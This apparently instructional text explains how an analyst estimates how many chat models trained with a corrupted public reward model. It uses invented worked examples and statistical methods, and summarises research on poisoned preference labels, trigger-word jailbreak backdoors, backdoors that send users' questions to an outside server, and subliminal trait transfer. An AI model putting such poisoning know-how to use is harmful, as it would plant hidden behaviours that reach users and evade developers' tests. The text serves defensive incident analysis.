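| What the analyst establishes | Chat models |
|---|---|
| Used a reward model, and the documents name X | 6 |
| Used a reward model, and the documents name a different one | 18 |
| Used a reward model, but the documents don't name it | 36 |
| Did not use a reward model | 40 |

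The lower bound is 6, which assumes that none of the 36 silent models used X. The upper bound assumes that all of them did:

$$6 + 36 = 42$$

The middle figure assumes that X was as common among the silent models as among those that name their reward model. X accounts for 6 of the 24 named reward models, or 25%. Applied to all 60 models that used one, this gives

$$\frac{6}{24} \times 60 = 15$$

This proportional estimate is imprecise because 24 models are a small sample. Wilson's formula, used earlier for disclosure rates, gives the 25% share a 95% interval of about 12% to 45%. If the models that don't disclose their reward model are otherwise similar to those that do, the middle figure could be from about 10 to 22.

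In practice, uncertain cases usually turn the 60 into a range, as with the disclosure rate. A developer who names one reward model for reinforcement learning may have used X-labelled pairs in an earlier DPO stage. Some of the 40 models in the last row could have learned from instruction data that X filtered. The upper bound holds only if the analyst has checked every stage of training or counts each unchecked model as possibly exposed.

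### When silence is not random

The middle figure depends on $s$, the share of silent models that used X. The total is $6 + 36s$. The proportional estimate sets $s$ at 25%, but the true share might differ for several reasons.

| Pattern | Use of X among silent models | Middle figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists copy a tutorial that uses X and write little documentation | Higher than 25% | Too low |
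| Companies use in-house reward models and don't name them | Lower | Too high |
| X's card asks users to credit it, and most do | Lower | Too high |
| Many silent models came out before the first bad revision | Lower | Too high |
| After the news, developers who used other reward models say so | Higher | Too low |
| After the news, developers who used X delete its name | Higher | Too low |

These patterns can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. The total is 24 if half the models whose reward model is undisclosed used X, but about 8 if only 5% did.

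The last two patterns are a good reason to work from copies of the documents saved before the announcement. If a developer later credibly reports using a different reward model, the analyst can still remove that chat model from the upper bound. But the analyst shouldn't use such statements to recalculate the 25% share, because developers who didn't use the corrupted reward model are more likely to speak up than those who did.

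The analyst can reduce the bias by splitting the models into groups and estimating each group separately. Suppose individuals made 10 of the 24 models with a named reward model, and 5 of those 10 used X. Companies made the other 14, and only one used X. If individuals also made 30 of the 36 silent models and companies made the other 6, the estimate is $5 + 30 \times 5/10 = 20$ for individuals' models and $1 + 6 \times 1/14 \approx 1.4$ for companies' models. The total is about 21 of the 100 models, instead of 15.

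Splitting doesn't help if the silent developers in a group differ from the others in ways the analyst can't see. It also leaves very few models in each group, so two or three groups are usually enough.

### How gaps compound along a chain

An analyst can connect a chat model to X through a preference dataset only if one document links the chat model to the dataset and another links the dataset to X. If each link has the same independent probability $q$ of appearing in a public document, the probability that a chain of $k$ links is fully visible is

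$$q^k$$

With $q = 0.4$, the disclosure rate in the invented example, visibility falls quickly:

| Chain | Links | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|
| X scores the chat model's responses during training | 1 | 40% |
| X labels a dataset, and the chat model trains on it | 2 | 16% |
| X labels a dataset, a second dataset reuses the labels, and the chat model trains on the second | 3 | 6.4% |

A simple count of documented cases will therefore overstate how common direct use of X is relative to use through data. To correct for this, the analyst can divide the number of visible chains by $q^k$. If $q$ is 0.4, four visible two-link chains suggest about 25 in total. This estimate is very sensitive to $q$, rising to 44 if $q$ is 0.3 and falling to 16 if $q$ is 0.5. For three-link chains, the correction is too unstable to be much use.

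The formula also assumes that good documentation of one link says nothing about the next. Suppose instead that half of all chains involve only careful developers, who document 70% of links, and the other half only careless ones, who document 10%. The average is still 40%, but 25% of two-link chains are fully visible:

$$\frac{0.7^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 0.25$$

Dividing by 0.16 would then make the total more than 50% too high. Independence is more plausible when different teams made the dataset and the chat model. Some chains are clearly much better documented than the example. Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered chains of up to eight links, but if $q$ were 0.4, only about one in 1,500 eight-link chains would be fully visible.

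The same problem affects descendants. In Chen and colleagues' sample of popular models, metadata correctly linked 68.5% of derived models to a parent. If that rate held in every generation, metadata would connect an exposed chat model to only 47% of its grandchildren and 32% of its great-grandchildren.

### Estimating the total from two kinds of document

Capture-recapture, described earlier as a way to estimate how many links an agent and a person both missed, can also estimate how many chat models used X. It needs two lists from different sources, but not a count of silent models.

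In another invented case, the analyst finds 12 chat models whose cards name X and 15 whose training code does. Six are on both lists, so the analyst has found 21 different models. The estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 15}{6} = 30$$

Cards identified 6 of the 15 models found through code, or 40%. If cards also identify 40% of all the models that used X, then the 12 models they identified imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 21 models, so about nine would be missing from both.

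With so few models, it is better to use a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, known as Chapman's estimator:

$$\frac{(12+1)(15+1)}{6+1} - 1 \approx 28.7$$

Its approximate 95% interval runs from 18 to 39. The analyst has already found 21 models, so the useful range is 21 to 39.

As before, the estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same models. That is likely here, because careful developers often document a reward model everywhere and careless ones nowhere. The same counts could easily come from 50 models:

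| Group | Models that used X | Named in card | Named in code | Named in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 20 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Other developers | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 15 | 6 |

Within each group the two sources are roughly independent, but the combined estimate is still only 30. Estimating each group separately helps if the analyst can tell them apart. That would work for the careful developers, where the formula gives the correct total of 20. For the others, the two sources do not overlap, so the basic formula fails.

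The estimate can also be too high. Developers who publish their training code may feel no need to repeat the reward model's name in the model card, which makes the overlap too small.

The two searches must also be separate. If the analyst finds a repository by following a link from a card, the second list depends on the first. Published data rarely solve this problem. Adhikesaven and colleagues, for example, don't report how many of their links appeared in both reports and code.

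The two-list method still cannot count models that are documented nowhere, because they cannot appear on either list. The upper bound of 42 in the first example did include such models, so the two methods estimate slightly different quantities.

### From exposed to affected

An exposed chat model counts as affected only if the exposure changed its behaviour. Experiments suggest that many exposed models might not be affected, but also that a simple test could miss those that are.

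In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted some of the human preference labels used to train reward models, aiming to make the models favour harmful answers only when a prompt contained a secret word. With 0.5% of the labels corrupted, a 7B reward model picked the safer answer about 43% of the time on prompts with the word, down from 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

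The chat models were much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B models with PPO, and harmful behaviour emerged only when about 5% of the labels were bad. At 3%, it emerged if PPO ran for two passes instead of one, or if the bad labels all concerned one topic. In the second case, the behaviour mostly stayed within that topic.

The 5% figure is not a safety threshold for checkpoint X, because Rando and Tramèr modelled a dishonest annotator who controls a small share of the labels, and someone who controls a published checkpoint has no such limit. However, they used the same prompts to train the reward model and the chat model. A developer who downloads X will probably use different prompts, which might make the fault less likely to carry over. The number of passes and the source of the prompts are therefore worth recording for each exposed model.

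The effect of a corrupted reward model can also depend on whether other training data was corrupted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting 5% of a reward model's training labels had no meaningful effect on a 1.7B chat model after PPO. Corrupted instruction data also had almost no effect if clean PPO followed. The harmful behaviour appeared when both were corrupted. Two chat models could therefore use X in the same way, and only the one with corrupted instruction data might be affected.

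DPO was more vulnerable. In the same 1.7B model, bad labels in 2% of the DPO data were enough to make the hidden behaviour appear on every test prompt containing the secret phrase, even when the instruction data was clean. Sanderson and colleagues also cite earlier work that found DPO easier to corrupt than PPO. A dataset that X labelled may therefore do more harm than X would as a live scorer, although the connection is harder to document.

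Later training doesn't reliably remove a fault. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training suppressed a behaviour that corrupted instruction data had planted. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a different behaviour, sending users' questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of tests. After reinforcement learning with clean data and clean rewards, the rate was 40% to 98% on prompts like those in training and 13% to 30% on new kinds of prompt.

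The difference probably arose from what the clean rewards favoured. A clean reward model penalises harmful answers. Asking the outside server produced more correct answers, so ordinary rewards for correctness strengthened the habit. But a second model with a weaker version of the habit showed no such increase after the same training.

A clean test result applies only to the model tested. In one of the runs by Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B showed no sign of the habit on training prompts for the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it showed the habit almost every time. A developer could therefore fine-tune an exposed but apparently normal chat model and end up with an affected one. Tests with ordinary prompts can also miss the problem. In a version where the habit depended on a particular phrase, Qwen3-8B's rate on new prompts rose to about 30% with the phrase and stayed at zero without it.

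Faults in rewards can reach deployed models without any attacker. Lai and colleagues cite OpenAI's "goblin" episode, in which the company traced a deployed model's behavioural problem to a reward signal. The problem went unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. Research on this effect suggests that filtering out visibly bad examples is not enough to make a dataset safe.

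In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a chat model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge instructed to love a particular animal supplied the preference labels. DPO on those labels made the chat model more likely to choose that animal as its favourite, while DPO on swapped labels made it less likely to. A second round of labelling and training sometimes strengthened the preference. The effects were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The judge and the chat model were copies of the same 7B model.

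Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's scores can carry a trait during reinforcement learning too. Small chat models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that favoured a particular animal scored them. The preference passed to the chat model in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. A fairly typical result, 0.035 on their scale, changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. When they used the same method with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable traits appeared in the chat models' answers in some settings.

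Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A hidden trait would therefore be less likely to pass to a model like Rufus-Air, whose reward model came from a different family. The difference in family doesn't protect against a reward model that openly favours bad answers, because any chat model can learn from those scores.

Traits seem to spread more widely through text than through scores. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference can pass through filtered data to a student with different starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Transfer between two different models can also work better in one direction than the other. An affected chat model could therefore pass a trait to unrelated models if other developers train on its responses. The analyst should list any public datasets that exposed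 chat models helped to write, separately from the datasets that X scored.

Choosing which examples to keep can be enough to spread a behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a 1B model's scores to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs, without changing their text or labels. DPO on the selected pairs still made chat models more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than DPO on a random selection. The limit given earlier on how much a filter can promote a behaviour applies only to behaviour that is visible in the rows, so an analyst could not have used it to detect the problem with this dataset.

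None of these experiments used a popular public reward model to train a full-size chat model, so they can't establish what share of exposed models would be affected in general. The analyst has to test the exposed models. If two of the six confirmed models in the first example were affected, the share would be 33%, but the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 70%. Multiplying 15 exposed models by 33% would give an estimate of five affected models, which is far more precise than the evidence allows.

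Testing an original model might make it unnecessary to test most of its 8-bit and 4-bit quantized copies, but merged models need their own tests. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary risks, such as jailbreaks, in a small number of original and derived models. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly behaved like their originals, while 2-bit copies sometimes differed sharply. Merged models tended to resemble either their riskiest or their safest parent.

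### Why downloads don't measure use in training

X's download count is easy to find but is a poor measure of spread, because it includes every download, whatever the files were used for. Many people download a reward model for benchmarks, for research on its biases or for ranking responses while serving users. An automated test that downloads a fresh copy every hour adds about 720 downloads a month without training anything.

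The download count also misses a lot of use. A team may download X once, copy it to its own servers and use it in fifty training runs. Someone who trains on a dataset that X labelled, as ArmoRM labelled the Magpie pairs, never downloads X.

Download counts are also unreliable for comparing the spread of two reward models. One with 100,000 downloads may appear in a popular tutorial, while another with 2,000 may have labelled a dataset used to train dozens of chat models. A sudden rise in downloads after a bad revision is at most a reason to look for new users from that period.

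Downloads of the exposed chat models are more informative because they roughly indicate how many people the corruption might reach. One exposed model near the start of a chain of derived models could reach more people than hundreds near the end. When Chen and colleagues divided each chain into thirds, models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads and those in the last third averaged 1,029.

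### Reporting the estimate

The report should let a reader change any assumption and recalculate the result. This template uses the first invented example, with some details added.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Corrupted checkpoint | X, all revisions, first uploaded on 3 March |
| Population | 100 chat models released between March and August, excluding quantized copies |
| Documents searched | Cards, reports, training code, public logs; saved before the announcement |
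| Lower bound | 6 |
| Proportional estimate | 15, or about 10 to 22 after allowing for sampling error |
| Upper bound | 42 |
| Main assumption | Silent developers used X as often as those who named their reward model |
| Result under another assumption | 21, if individuals and companies are estimated separately |
| Version certainty | All 6 name X's exact repository; 5 of the 36 silent models name a family that includes X |
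| Route | 4 by reinforcement learning, 2 through DPO data |
| Recorded descendants | 85, probably incomplete |
| Tested and affected | 2 of the 6 confirmed models |
| Contact first | The 5 family-only models, then the makers of two widely used datasets with no named scorer |

If some revisions of X are clean, there should be two lower bounds. The first counts only chat models with evidence of training with a bad revision. The second adds those for which the repository is named but the revision is not. The first is useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model, and the second is probably better for deciding what to test.

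The contact list should start with the cases where an answer would matter most. A family-only model is more likely to have used X than an ordinary silent one. A silent model with many downloads or descendants should also be near the top of the list, even if it probably didn't use X. Dataset makers are often the best people to ask, since one reply can settle the status of every chat model trained on their data.

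This order is sensible for finding exposed models, but it gives a poor sample for estimating the total. If the analyst contacts only the developers they most suspect, the share who used X will be too high to apply to the rest. A random sample is therefore worth contacting too. Suppose the analyst reaches the developers of 12 randomly chosen silent models, and 6 of those models used X. The lower bound rises from 6 to 12, the upper bound falls from 42 to 36, and the middle estimate becomes 24.

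The analyst should ask each developer which repository the training run loaded, when the team downloaded it, and whether the code specified a revision. Many won't remember, but a developer who still has the weights file can compute its checksum, which will usually identify the revision even without a record.
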